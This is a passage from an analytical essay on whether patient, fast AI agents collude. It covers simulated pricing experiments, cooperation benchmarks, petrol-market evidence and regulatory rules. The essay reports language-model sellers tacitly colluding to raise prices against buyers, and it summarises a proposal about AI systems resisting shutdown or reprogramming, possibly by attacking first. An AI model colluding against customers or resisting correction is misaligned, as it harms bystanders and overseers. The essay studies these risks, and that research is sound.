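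The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents a discount factor of 0. Each run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or at round 1,000. The results are averages over ten runs per condition.

| Two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Rounds until the run ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
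| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| Both patient, one without the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Both patient, 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

Ten runs is a small sample, but the differences between the first four rows are large compared with the variation between runs. The prices of two patient sellers varied by only about 0.03 from run to run.

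Although the price is only 22 per cent higher, two sellers who both charge 1.80 in this market have a profit index of about 0.9, so they earn nearly as much as a single owner could. Frick's neural networks reached only about 0.3 after 50,000 rounds in the same market. If sellers change prices once an hour, the language models' 195 rounds take about eight days, compared with more than a century for the Q-learning programs.

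The agents' written explanations often mention stability and avoiding a price war, which fits the theory of threats. Keppo and colleagues don't treat these explanations as evidence of how the model reaches its prices. They also didn't run a common test from Q-learning simulations, which is to force one seller to cut its price and observe the response. It is therefore unclear how much of the 22 per cent depends on expected retaliation.

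Retaliation is a less likely explanation for the mixed pair, in which one seller is patient and the other myopic. Collusion should fail if either seller cares only about the present round, as Keppo and colleagues also predict from their own model. Yet prices stayed 10 per cent above the competitive level. One possible reason is price leadership, in which the patient seller holds a steady price and the myopic one makes its most profitable reply. Under the demand function, the patient seller would then do best at a price of about 1.64 and its rival at about 1.55. These prices average about 8 per cent above the competitive level and don't depend on any threat.

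In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. The myopic seller earned more than the patient one, but both earned more than they would have under competition. Putting a myopic seller into the market therefore helped buyers but didn't bring prices down to the competitive level.

### Unequal data

The agent without its rival's price history could see only its own prices, sales and profits. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, it settled on 1.60 early and hardly reacted. The better-informed agent tried a higher price, found that its rival didn't follow, and moved to 1.55 to take some of the rival's customers.

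The paper's model shows why missing data should weaken collusion. Let g again be the one-round gain from cheating divided by the loss from a round of punishment. If the rival detects a breach with probability ρ, and never discovers one it missed at the time, the critical discount factor rises from g/(1 + g) to

g/(g + ρ).

When g is 1, the threshold for δ is 0.5 if detection is certain, 0.67 if the chance of detection is 50%, and 0.91 if it is 10%. An agent with a δ of 0.95 exceeds all three thresholds, so in theory even a 10% chance of detection would be enough to deter a breach. But the agent in the experiment seems to have made almost no attempt to infer its rival's price from its own sales.

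### More sellers and different software

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents. They compared all the prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But with this demand function, the competitive price falls as sellers are added, while the monopoly price rises because there are more products. The last column of the table compares each result with the competitive price for the same number of sellers, calculated from the demand function.

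| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Reported increase | Increase over own competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly, perhaps partly because 2.00 is a round number that several agents could settle on independently. Four sellers took 542 rounds on average to reach stable prices. Five sellers never did within 1,000 rounds, and the price reported for them is the lowest of their five prices in the last round, so their average price was higher. Collusion weakened with more sellers, as it does among people, but five sellers still charged well above the competitive price, so the paper's conclusion that collusion fails to emerge with five is too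 strong.

Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a smaller one from the same family hardly lowered prices, although prices took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one eventually followed. A difference in ability may therefore help sellers coordinate by making it clear who leads.

Mixing different kinds of algorithm had a bigger effect. Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning programs against each other until their behaviour was stable, then paired them with the language model. Prices never settled. In the last round, the lower of the two prices was 2 per cent above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above when the program was still learning. The language model tried to hold a steady high price, but the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices.

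The paper suggests that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of pricing software. This evidence offers some support, but it covers only one pairing over 1,000 rounds, and a Q-learning program may need far longer to adapt to a new rival.

### Repetition compared with other ways to cooperate

Repeated play is only one way to make cooperation worthwhile. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared it with three others:

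- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round but see what their current partner did in recent rounds. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Agents can let a third party choose for them, according to a published plan that depends on who else has done the same.
- **Contracts.** Agents can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

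The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own points. In the repetition and reputation games, the chance of another round was 80 per cent. Each combination of models ran three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

The experiments used four games. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both are paid the lower number, and whoever named it takes a further 2 from the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds.

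The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single round | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
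| Reputation, simple version | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In a single round, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, so a long horizon made a large difference. The agents usually gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating. But repetition was much less effective in the public goods game, where a player can't punish one free-rider without also hurting the third player, and in the traveller's dilemma, where players can undercut each other by small steps. People also cooperate less in larger groups and when they can cooperate partially.

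Contracts and mediation did better on average, but both need someone outside the game to enforce the payments or carry out the plan. Repetition doesn't need anyone like this, so it is the closest of the four to tacit collusion.

Changing partners roughly halved the gains from cooperation, even though the agents could see their partners' records. In theory, reputation can sustain full cooperation in all four games. But agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet, so a good record brought no reward. Giving the agents more information about earlier partners made the results slightly worse. Learning programs also coordinated less when their rivals kept changing.

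Tewolde and colleagues then used the payoffs to calculate what would happen if users gradually moved to the models that earned the most. With repetition, cooperation rose from 59 to 99 per cent of the possible gain, because models that cooperated badly lost their users. Without any of the four arrangements, it fell from 7 to 2 per cent. Competition between models could therefore strengthen agreements between agents that meet repeatedly. The calculation assumes that the models stay the same and that their users gain from cooperation in the same way as the players.

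Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. With a permanent partner, the average payoff was 1.86 at 70 per cent, 1.77 at 80 per cent and 1.84 at 90 per cent, with no clear trend. All three probabilities are above the thresholds for this game, but in human experiments cooperation usually keeps rising with the chance of another round even above those thresholds. With changing partners and simple records, the payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose, the opposite of what theory predicts.

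### Patience or instruction-following?

These experiments suggest that language models distinguish a single round from a long relationship but respond only weakly to differences in between. In Keppo and colleagues' market, sellers can sustain even the monopoly price by threatening a return to competition once the discount factor reaches about 0.4. The main comparisons use discount factors of 0 and 0.95, so they can't show whether prices change at that threshold. Sellers that calculated their incentives correctly could collude as fully at 0.5 as at 0.95, while sellers that simply associated a high discount factor with high prices would probably charge less at 0.5.

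The paper's check with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, points towards association. It used only five runs per condition.

| GPT-5-mini sellers | Average price | Compared with 1.47 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both patient | 2.31 | +57% |
| One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | +36% |
| Both patient, unequal data | 2.09 | +42% |
| Both myopic | 1.05 | −29% |
| Both patient, told to avoid collusion | 1.04 | −29% |

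The order of the first four rows broadly matches the theory, but the prices don't. Two patient sellers charged well above the monopoly price of 1.92, which drove away so many buyers that their profit index was only about 0.14. Two myopic sellers charged barely more than their cost, although a seller that cares only about the current round should charge 1.47. The sellers behaved as if they used the discount factor to decide which way to move the price, and they moved it too far in both directions.

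A general instruction to avoid collusion lowered the price to about cost, even with a discount factor of 0.95. This shows how much control the owner has, and the instruction could be an easy safeguard. However, Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have little reason to include it and that regulators would struggle to verify it.

Experiments that set an agent's horizon in its prompt therefore mostly measure how the model responds to instructions about patience. This may not matter much to buyers, because an owner would set an agent's patience in the same way and the resulting prices are just as high. But it does mean that we can't use the critical discount factor to predict what these agents will do at an untested δ, or when the prompt doesn't mention the future.

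Newer models may follow the theory more closely. GPT-5 was the only model to take the easy gain in a known last round, and the 2025 models in *CoopEval* defected in single rounds much more consistently than the older GPT-4o. If this trend continues, agents will cooperate less when cheating pays and more reliably when it doesn't. But the newest models named in these experiments date from 2025, so the results may not apply to the agents firms use by late 2026.

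### Speed

None of these experiments varies the speed of interaction separately from the horizon. The prompts give a discount factor or a chance of stopping, but a round has no fixed length in calendar time. As in the Q-learning simulations, a δ of 0.95 could therefore describe patient or impatient agents, depending on how long a round lasts. The results also can't show whether faster interaction would weaken collusion under noisy monitoring, because agents in most of the experiments see their rivals' actions exactly.

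A direct test would vary the time between rounds and scale profits per round to match, while keeping the yearly discount rate and the expected length of the relationship fixed. The agents would see every price in one version and only their own sales in another, with a fixed flow of customers per day in the second. According to the theory, shorter rounds should support more collusion in the first version and could support less in the second.

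Language-model agents are also limited in how quickly they can set prices. Keppo and colleagues' runs took roughly 48 to 72 hours for 1,000 rounds, or three to four minutes per round, because the model wrote out its reasoning before each price. Better hardware or a smaller model would shorten this. A firm could also have the language model write a simple pricing rule and let ordinary software apply it within milliseconds. The rule would then determine how the seller retaliated until the language model revised the rule.

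## Evidence from markets that already use pricing algorithms

Companies have used software to set prices for years, so any effect on competition should be visible in the prices customers pay. Much of the evidence comes from online shops and petrol stations, because researchers can record their prices hour by hour. This evidence is messier than a simulation's because nobody assigned the software to firms at random, and researchers can't tell from a price how patient a firm is or what its managers intended.

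### Five online retailers

Brown and MacKay began their work on fast and slow sellers by recording the hourly prices of seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. They collected about 3.6 million prices from April 2018 to October 2019. They label the retailers A to E without disclosing which is which. The last two columns of the table show how much more each retailer charged than A for the same product.

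| Retailer | When it can change prices | Products repriced on an average day | Whole period | Last three months, products sold by all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Any hour | 37% | – | – |
| B | Any hour | 9% | +7% | +12% |
| C | Early each morning | 0.8% | +10% | +21% |
| D | Early on Sundays | 2% | +28% | +40% |
| E | Early on Sundays | 2% | +33% | +52% |

Slower retailers charged more. Differences in product range don't explain the gap, because it is even larger for products that all five sold. This fits the prediction that a fast seller undercuts a slow one. But five retailers is a small sample, and they differ in more than their software. For example, four of them have a large network of physical shops, and some customers may be willing to pay more at a chain they know.

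Brown and MacKay tested whether the fast retailers reacted to the slow ones by comparing weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have but didn't. In the 72 hours after a change at D, A made 0.8 more changes to the same product's price than it otherwise would have, compared with an average of 5.7. B made 0.3 more, compared with an average of 0.9. Neither retailer became more active before D's changes, so the three probably weren't all responding to the same news about costs or demand.

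The full reaction took two to three days to appear, although A and B could change prices within an hour. Brown and MacKay suggest that the fast retailers may need this time to collect and process their rivals' prices. A rival thinking of undercutting A would care about how long A takes to react, not how often A can reprice. The test also counts price rises and cuts alike, so it can't distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition.

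The data don't include a period before the fast software arrived, so the 5 per cent rise in average prices mentioned earlier comes from Brown and MacKay's model, not from a direct comparison of prices before and after.

Smaller sellers can also pay for faster repricing. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown say repricer.com charged $79 a month to update prices hourly and $249 to respond to competitors within 90 seconds. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, the same company advises sellers to make their boldest price changes at times of day when their rivals aren't updating prices. In theory, those are also the best times to cheat on a collusive agreement.

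### Pricing software at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how pricing software based on machine learning affected the margins of German petrol stations. Stations have had to report their prices to a public database almost immediately since 2013, and the software became widely available to them in 2017, so the periods before and after can be compared.

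They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from the prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article of the same title. They looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's behaviour: how many times a day it changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each aspect, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

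A station might buy the software in response to a change in local competition, so comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading. The study therefore approximated the decision by a brand's headquarters to support the software, using the share of the brand's stations that had adopted it. That decision is unlikely to depend on conditions around one station. The method would still fail if a brand changed its pricing in some other way at the same time.

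Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put this rise at almost 40 per cent compared with markets where no station adopted. A summary of a later talk by Ershov, published by the marketing research institute MSI (2024), gives 30 per cent.

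Stations without local competitors didn't gain, as they should have if the software had raised profits only by predicting demand better. This suggests that the software weakened competition. The results don't fit the theory that one fast seller is enough to raise prices, because there was no significant rise when only one competitor adopted the software. But a sole adopter may not have gained much speed advantage, because German stations already changed their prices often.

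Explanations other than collusion remain. Commenting on an earlier version of the study, Brown and MacKay noted that margins could also rise because both stations had committed to automatic pricing rules. Another possible explanation is that competing stations bought the same software. Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov couldn't see which software each station used and recommend that competition authorities carry out a census to find out.

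Some of the evidence looks like retaliation. In markets where every station had adopted pricing algorithms, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The faster response is partly a result of the method, which is more likely to count a station as an adopter if it suddenly starts responding faster to competitors. The difference between cuts and rises is more informative, because a seller that simply makes its most profitable reply would normally follow its rival in both directions. But petrol stations also often match price cuts quickly in ordinary competition.

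### Two years to raise margins

According to Frick, margins rose gradually over a couple of years, in a market where prices changed about once an hour. That is roughly 17,500 price changes, far fewer than the million rounds that simulated Q-learning programs need. One reason for the difference may be that commercial software is trained before it sets prices. Clark and Ershov say that developers train it on past prices, sales and costs.

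The delay also suggests that speed alone didn't raise the margins. Two identical sellers with a one-year relationship who change prices once a day have a discount factor far above the critical value of 0.5, so German stations were probably fast enough to collude before they bought the software. The software may have helped by monitoring every competitor constantly, or by finding a high price that station managers hadn't settled on themselves.

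The data don't show how patient the stations were, because a very impatient owner and a very patient one could both sustain the same high price. With daily price changes, a station exceeds the 0.5 threshold if it looks more than about a day and a half ahead.

### Simple rules and shared suppliers

Much of the pricing software in use is simpler than a language-model agent. Brown and MacKay say that a typical online pricing algorithm applies a fixed adjustment to the average price of a set of competitors. On Amazon, one seller's software set the price of a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27 per cent. Neither rule included a check on whether anyone would buy the book, and its price eventually reached nearly $24 million.

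A language-model agent would probably notice such an absurd price, and it could understand why a rival might retaliate. The studies of allergy medicine and German petrol don't cover such agents, since the medicine data end in 2019 and most of the petrol stations' apparent adoptions of pricing algorithms date from 2017. The studies are better evidence about fast, automatic reactions than about what agents do when they can reason about a long relationship.

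Speed may also matter less than what competitors know about each other. Clark and Ershov report that in 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs in the United States filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, alleging that landlords used its rent-setting software to coordinate on higher prices. A similar case concerned Las Vegas hotels and revenue-management software called Rainmaker. In such cases, one supplier can collect data from many competitors and use it to advise all of them. The theory of noisy monitoring suggests that this would help sellers collude even if they changed prices only once a month.

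### One price a day in Western Australia

If fast reactions make collusion easier, a government might try to slow the market down. Since 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. The scheme was meant to help drivers compare prices.

The Australian competition authority and researchers have disagreed about the effect on prices. Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that most academic work finds higher prices and tacit collusion, citing, among others, a 2019 study by Byrne and de Roos, *Learning to Coordinate*. Frick describes the study's example as collusion between people that also took a couple of years to develop. Sellers therefore learned to coordinate in a market where each could change its price only once a day, and without the learning algorithms that later spread in Germany.

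Germany's public database, introduced in 2013, also made prices easier to compare but left stations free to change them at any time. Conjeaud and colleagues, citing a 2026 study by Montag and colleagues, report that the database increased competition. This fits their own simulations, in which algorithms colluded less when they changed prices at different times. But this evidence compares only two places, which differ in many other ways.

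The effects of public prices may also change with sellers' technology. When the database opened, drivers could use it to find the cheapest station. A few years later, pricing software could use the same data to learn from past prices and track every competitor's prices. A policy that helped buyers at first could therefore have made it easier for sellers to use software to raise margins later.

### Austria's limit on price rises and Germany's noon rule

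Austria took a different approach in 2011, when it limited petrol stations to one price rise a day but let them cut prices at any time. It also published prices only for the cheaper half of stations, which gave stations a reason to compete for a place on the list. Studies of Austria have not found a clear effect on average prices, according to Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*

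Germany introduced a similar limit on 1 April 2026, after the war in Iran pushed up fuel prices. Stations may now raise prices only at noon but can still cut them as often as they like. The bill put before the German parliament provided for fines of up to €100,000 and an evaluation after one year. Unlike Austria, Germany continued to publish every station's prices.

Before the change, German stations adjusted their prices more than 20 times a day, in seven or eight cycles of a sharp rise followed by gradual cuts. Jung and colleagues studied margins at about 15,000 stations for two weeks on either side of the change. Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre, or roughly €3 before VAT on a 50-litre tank. The increase was largest just after the rule began and then shrank. It was slightly larger at small and independent stations than at the major brands, and weak or absent in eastern Germany.

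This is early evidence, and the war makes it hard to interpret. The rule applied to every station at once, so there were no unaffected stations to compare against. Any other change in the petrol market at the start of April could have contributed to the rise. Diesel margins rose by only 2 to 3 cents, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect on petrol.

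Later reports agree that prices have become steadier, but not that they have fallen. The German government's first evaluation found only six to seven price changes a day, and Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that fuel has probably not become cheaper. In July, the German competition authority's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026) also reported far fewer price swings. It added that stations had passed on most but not all of a cut in energy tax, which further complicates comparisons with prices before the rule.

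Opposition to the rule was growing by September 2026. dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reports an initiative by the state of Schleswig-Holstein, and ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, debated whether to abolish the rule. ntv also says that prices did not fall as hoped.

### Why slower price changes may not lower prices

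A daily limit hardly affects the discount factor. Even for sellers with a one-year relationship, collusion would become impossible only if they had to wait nearly eight months between price changes, and no government is likely to impose such a long wait on petrol stations. Western Australia's rule gives a station that undercuts its rivals a full day of extra sales, but that gain is small compared with a year of high margins.

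The German rule doesn't slow retaliation, because sellers punish an undercutter by cutting their own prices, which they can still do at any time. Only the return to high prices has to wait until noon.

The noon rule may even make that return easier. Without it, a station that raises its price first loses customers until its competitors follow, so each station has a reason to wait for another to go first. In experiments, this risk of cooperating alone strongly affects whether people cooperate. If stations can raise prices only at noon, they can all do so together. Jung and colleagues likewise warn that more predictable prices could help stations coordinate without an agreement.

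Prices could also rise without any coordination. The economist Justus Haucap, who co-wrote the German study, pointed out in an expert statement to the Bundestag that a station might be less willing to cut its price in the afternoon if it can't raise the price again for the night. A higher margin after the rule is therefore not enough to show that stations are colluding. The same reluctance could explain why margins rose at independent stations as well as at the big brands. Haucap suggested considering a fixed time in the evening for price increases instead.

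The rule does help drivers who can choose when to buy. Compared with before the rule, margins were lower from 4 a.m. to noon and higher from noon to midnight. Drivers who know this can fill up in the morning, but those who run low on a long journey may have to pay the afternoon price.

To weaken the threat of retaliation, a government would have to delay price cuts made in response to a competitor. But stations also compete by matching each other's cuts, so such a rule could raise prices in markets where nobody is colluding.

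## Whether a wider choice of agreements works against people

High petrol margins are one example of a broader worry about AI agents. The argument behind it has five steps.

1. AI agents can be patient, fast and long-lived. This is an empirical claim, and only the speed is well established. Owners can set an agent's horizon, but a language model's own patience changes with the wording of the question.
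2. Patience, speed and long relationships widen the set of self-enforcing agreements. This is a theorem for agents that see each other's moves. If they see only noisy signals, patience still helps but speed can hurt.
3. Some of the added agreements harm people. A single example establishes this, and price-fixing provides one.
4. Agents will often settle on the harmful agreements. This is mostly an assumption, although agents have done so in simulated markets.
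5. People will be too slow to respond. This is also an assumption.

Patience and fast interaction make many helpful agreements possible, as well as harmful ones. To conclude that a wider choice of agreements works against people, one must also claim that agents will settle on the harmful ones, and people often leave that claim out.

### Two agents and a customer

Suppose two agents sell to the same customer. If both collude, each earns 2 per round and the customer loses 3. If both compete, each earns 1 and the customer loses nothing. If only one colludes, it earns 0, its competitor earns 3, and the customer again loses nothing.

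The agents face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, so collusion becomes self-enforcing once the effective discount factor δ reaches 1/2. Each round of collusion earns the agents 2 more in total than competition and leaves the customer 3 worse off, but the threshold depends only on the agents' payoffs.

So far the customer has no move. Now suppose she can end both contracts and buy elsewhere on competitive terms, and the agents know she will do so as soon as she notices collusion. Treat the payoffs as yearly flows, and let D be the time she takes to notice and leave. By colluding, each agent earns 2 a year until D and nothing afterwards. By competing, each earns 1 a year for as long as the relationship lasts. Competing is at least as good for both if

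exp(−(r + h)D) ≥ 1/2.

If the relationship lasts one year on average (r + h = 1.05), she has about 7.9 months to notice and leave. If it lasts ten years (r + h = 0.15), she has about 4.6 years. The length of the agents' rounds doesn't matter, so agents that change prices every second give her as much time as agents that change them once a month. More patient agents give her longer because they have more to lose. A person much slower than software can therefore still be fast enough, provided she eventually notices.

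She is less well protected if she has nowhere else to go. Suppose there is no other supplier and the service is worth 2 per round to her when the agents compete. If they collude in every round, she gets −1 per round and should leave. But if they collude in slightly less than two rounds out of three, she averages slightly more than 0 per round, so she has a reason to stay. People with no contract to end, such as the neighbours of a factory that two agents run badly, may have no way to respond.

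Patience also supports agreements with the customer. Suppose an agent earns 1 per round by doing good work, or 3 once by doing bad work, after which the customer leaves. Good work earns at least as much as bad work if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, so δ must be at least 2/3. Making the agents impatient enough to stop the collusion would therefore also stop the good work.

### Collusion as a risk and cooperation as a goal

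*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats collusion as one of three ways groups of AI agents can fail. The others are conflict and miscoordination (agents with the same goal failing to work together). It warns that AI systems may learn to collude without their developers' intent, and that the speed, scale and complexity of their actions could make this hard to see. It acknowledges that most research on AI collusion is speculative or confined to simple settings. It lists caring more about future rewards among the traits that could help agents avoid conflict, but the same trait would make collusion easier to sustain.

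Conitzer and Oesterheld mainly want AI agents to cooperate, and one of their examples shows how bystanders can suffer when they don't cooperate. Two agents each provide one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and the public cares only about this overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if they tie.

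If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so each wants to go slightly lower than the other. Although both agents want almost the same thing as the public, the only one-round equilibrium is a quality of 0, where each gets 2. If they play repeatedly and drop to 0 permanently after any breach, a quality of 7 is self-enforcing once δ reaches (10 − 9)/(10 − 2), or 1/8. Here the agents' patience benefits the bystanders.

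These two positions are compatible, because cooperation between agents can help or harm other people.

In 2021 there was also good reason to doubt that learning algorithms could collude in real markets at all. Dorner (2021) argued in *Algorithmic collusion* that the markets used in simulations were too simple to have most of the problems of real ones. Agents might struggle to understand each other, communicate or make commitments, and they lacked the norms and institutions that help people cooperate. Dorner thought it was probably too early to change competition law for self-learning algorithms, but expected research on cooperative AI to make collusion more feasible.

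The doubts about ability are now partly out of date, since language-model agents have reached near-monopoly prices within about 200 rounds of a simulated market. Dorner's other main conclusion, that shared pricing software might already need new laws, has held up better.

### Repeated trade between people and AI systems

The customer in the example relies on the agents' interest in her future business. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a possible conflict between people and future AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and have their own goals. Companies would want to switch off or reprogram an AI system whose goals differed from theirs. The system would want to prevent this, possibly by attacking first. In the paper's one-round model, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack.

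One proposal would give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. A contract between people and AI systems not to attack each other would be useless, because the victims of a breach might not survive to sue. But the two sides could make many small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a new medicine. Each trade would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future trade.

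Whether patience helps depends on what the AI system would earn after winning. Suppose trade is worth v a year to it, while an attack would bring a one-off net gain of L and then w a year. If we ignore other ways the relationship might end, peace is at least as good when

(v − w)/r ≥ L.

Patience gives an AI system more reason to keep the peace if trade is worth more each year than victory, and more reason to attack if victory is worth more. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain valuable for a long time because people may keep a comparative advantage in some tasks. AI systems could then gain by leaving those tasks to people, even if the systems were better at everything. The proposal depends heavily on this prediction, and it is not meant for systems so powerful that they could reliably defeat humanity.

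### Agents that fail to coordinate

Recent experiments show that agents often don't coordinate when they could gain from it, contrary to what the argument for concern assumes. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran 77 scenarios in which several people's agents shared a resource. They compared teams of agents, one for each person, with a single agent, called the coordinator, that served everyone. They ran each scenario with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

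In one group of scenarios, researchers' agents shared a limited overnight computing budget. The table shows the value of the work they completed as a share of the maximum possible.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents without messages | 7% | 2% |

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5.

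In another group of scenarios, personal assistants placed a joint order or booking, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before seeing the message.

Simple changes greatly improved results. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that Opus 5 had failed. When they blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, it honoured the request in 73 per cent of reruns, compared with 46 per cent of ordinary reruns. In a clinic scenario, clearer instructions raised the same model's success rate in booking urgent patients from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent.

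These results suggest that large groups of agents are less likely to spontaneously organise complicated schemes against people. They are weaker evidence about two sellers who each watch the other's price, because that task is much simpler. They also don't cover repeated-game incentives, since the agents had no later tasks together in which to reward or punish each other. The failures themselves harmed the agents' own users.

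### What might favour one agreement over another

If δ is 0.9 in the example with two agents and a customer, the agents could compete in every round, collude in every round, or do many things in between. The biggest gap in the argument for concern is that we don't know which equilibrium they would reach. Conitzer and Oesterheld call equilibrium selection important and understudied. They also point out that if each agent acts on the equilibrium that suits it slightly better, the combined result may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

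In experiments with language models, the wording of instructions mattered more than the chance of another round. But the owner who writes the instructions may also profit from high prices.

Shared training could lead agents to the same choice without any threat. An agent that faces a near-copy of itself might reason that the other will probably make the same choice. In the three-party example, let p be the chance that the two agents choose alike. An agent that reasons this way expects 2p from colluding and p + 3(1 − p) from competing, so it colludes if p is at least 3/4. The reasoning applies even in a single round, so a short horizon or a new partner would not prevent collusion. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that philosophers dispute whether the reasoning is sound, and that only some learning methods produce it.

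Making the same choice isn't always useful. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents sent jobs to two simulated servers, one that could handle six jobs per round and one that could handle two. In one test, nine agents had a last chance to submit their jobs after learning that the larger server had recovered from a failure. In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose the larger server. It completed six jobs while the smaller server stood idle, although the two could have completed eight.

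Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread out more and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number.

Two sellers can collude by charging the same high price, whereas sharing servers requires agents to make different choices. Shared training could therefore help some harmful agreements more than some useful ones. This is only an inference, because the server experiment didn't involve prices.

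Agents may also choose an agreement because it stands out. Game theorists call such an agreement a focal point, or Schelling point. A round price or a legal time for price increases can be one. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can work this way too, because millions of people can use it to know what to expect from one another even when nobody enforces it.

Users would switch to the most successful models, so competition between software suppliers could favour whatever agreements earn owners the most, even when those agreements harm bystanders.

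Training each model to avoid harming people should favour harmless agreements, but it may not be enough. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shen, Zhu and colleagues warn that agents trained this way can still complete unethical or illegal tasks when they work as a group.

Whether agents tend towards harmful agreements depends a great deal on what their developers, owners and governments decide, because they can use instructions, training and law to take the customer's loss into account. Similarity, round numbers and profits don't reflect that loss by themselves.

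### What people can change

People can also change the conditions under which agents meet. The table compares five measures.

| Measure | Effect on harmful agreements | Damage to useful cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter tenure | Very small for fast agents, unless tenure is extremely short | Agents have less reason to do good work for repeat customers |
| Changing partners | Lowered prices in simulations with learning programs | Roughly halved language models' gains from cooperation |
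| Hiding rivals' moves | Makes cheating harder to detect, but some programs reached high prices anyway | Buyers may lose price comparisons, and teams lose information they need |
| Updating at different times | Reduced collusion in simulations, except when programs saw the rival's current price | Agents that need to act together may get in each other's way |
| Mixing different kinds of agent | One mixed pair never settled on a stable high price | Agents may find it harder to predict each other in shared tasks |

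Shortening tenure is the least promising of these options against fast agents. In the three-party example, if the agents act once an hour, δ falls below 1/2 only when their relationship lasts less than about an hour and a half on average. Replacing the software also doesn't necessarily end the relationship.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, suggest restricting the planning horizon, shared memory or communication of agents found to be colluding. This would do less damage than restricting every agent from the start, but a developer could evade the penalty by releasing a slightly altered agent under a new name. Idowu and colleagues also warn that harsh penalties could discourage legitimate cooperation, because current detection methods cannot reliably distinguish it from collusion.

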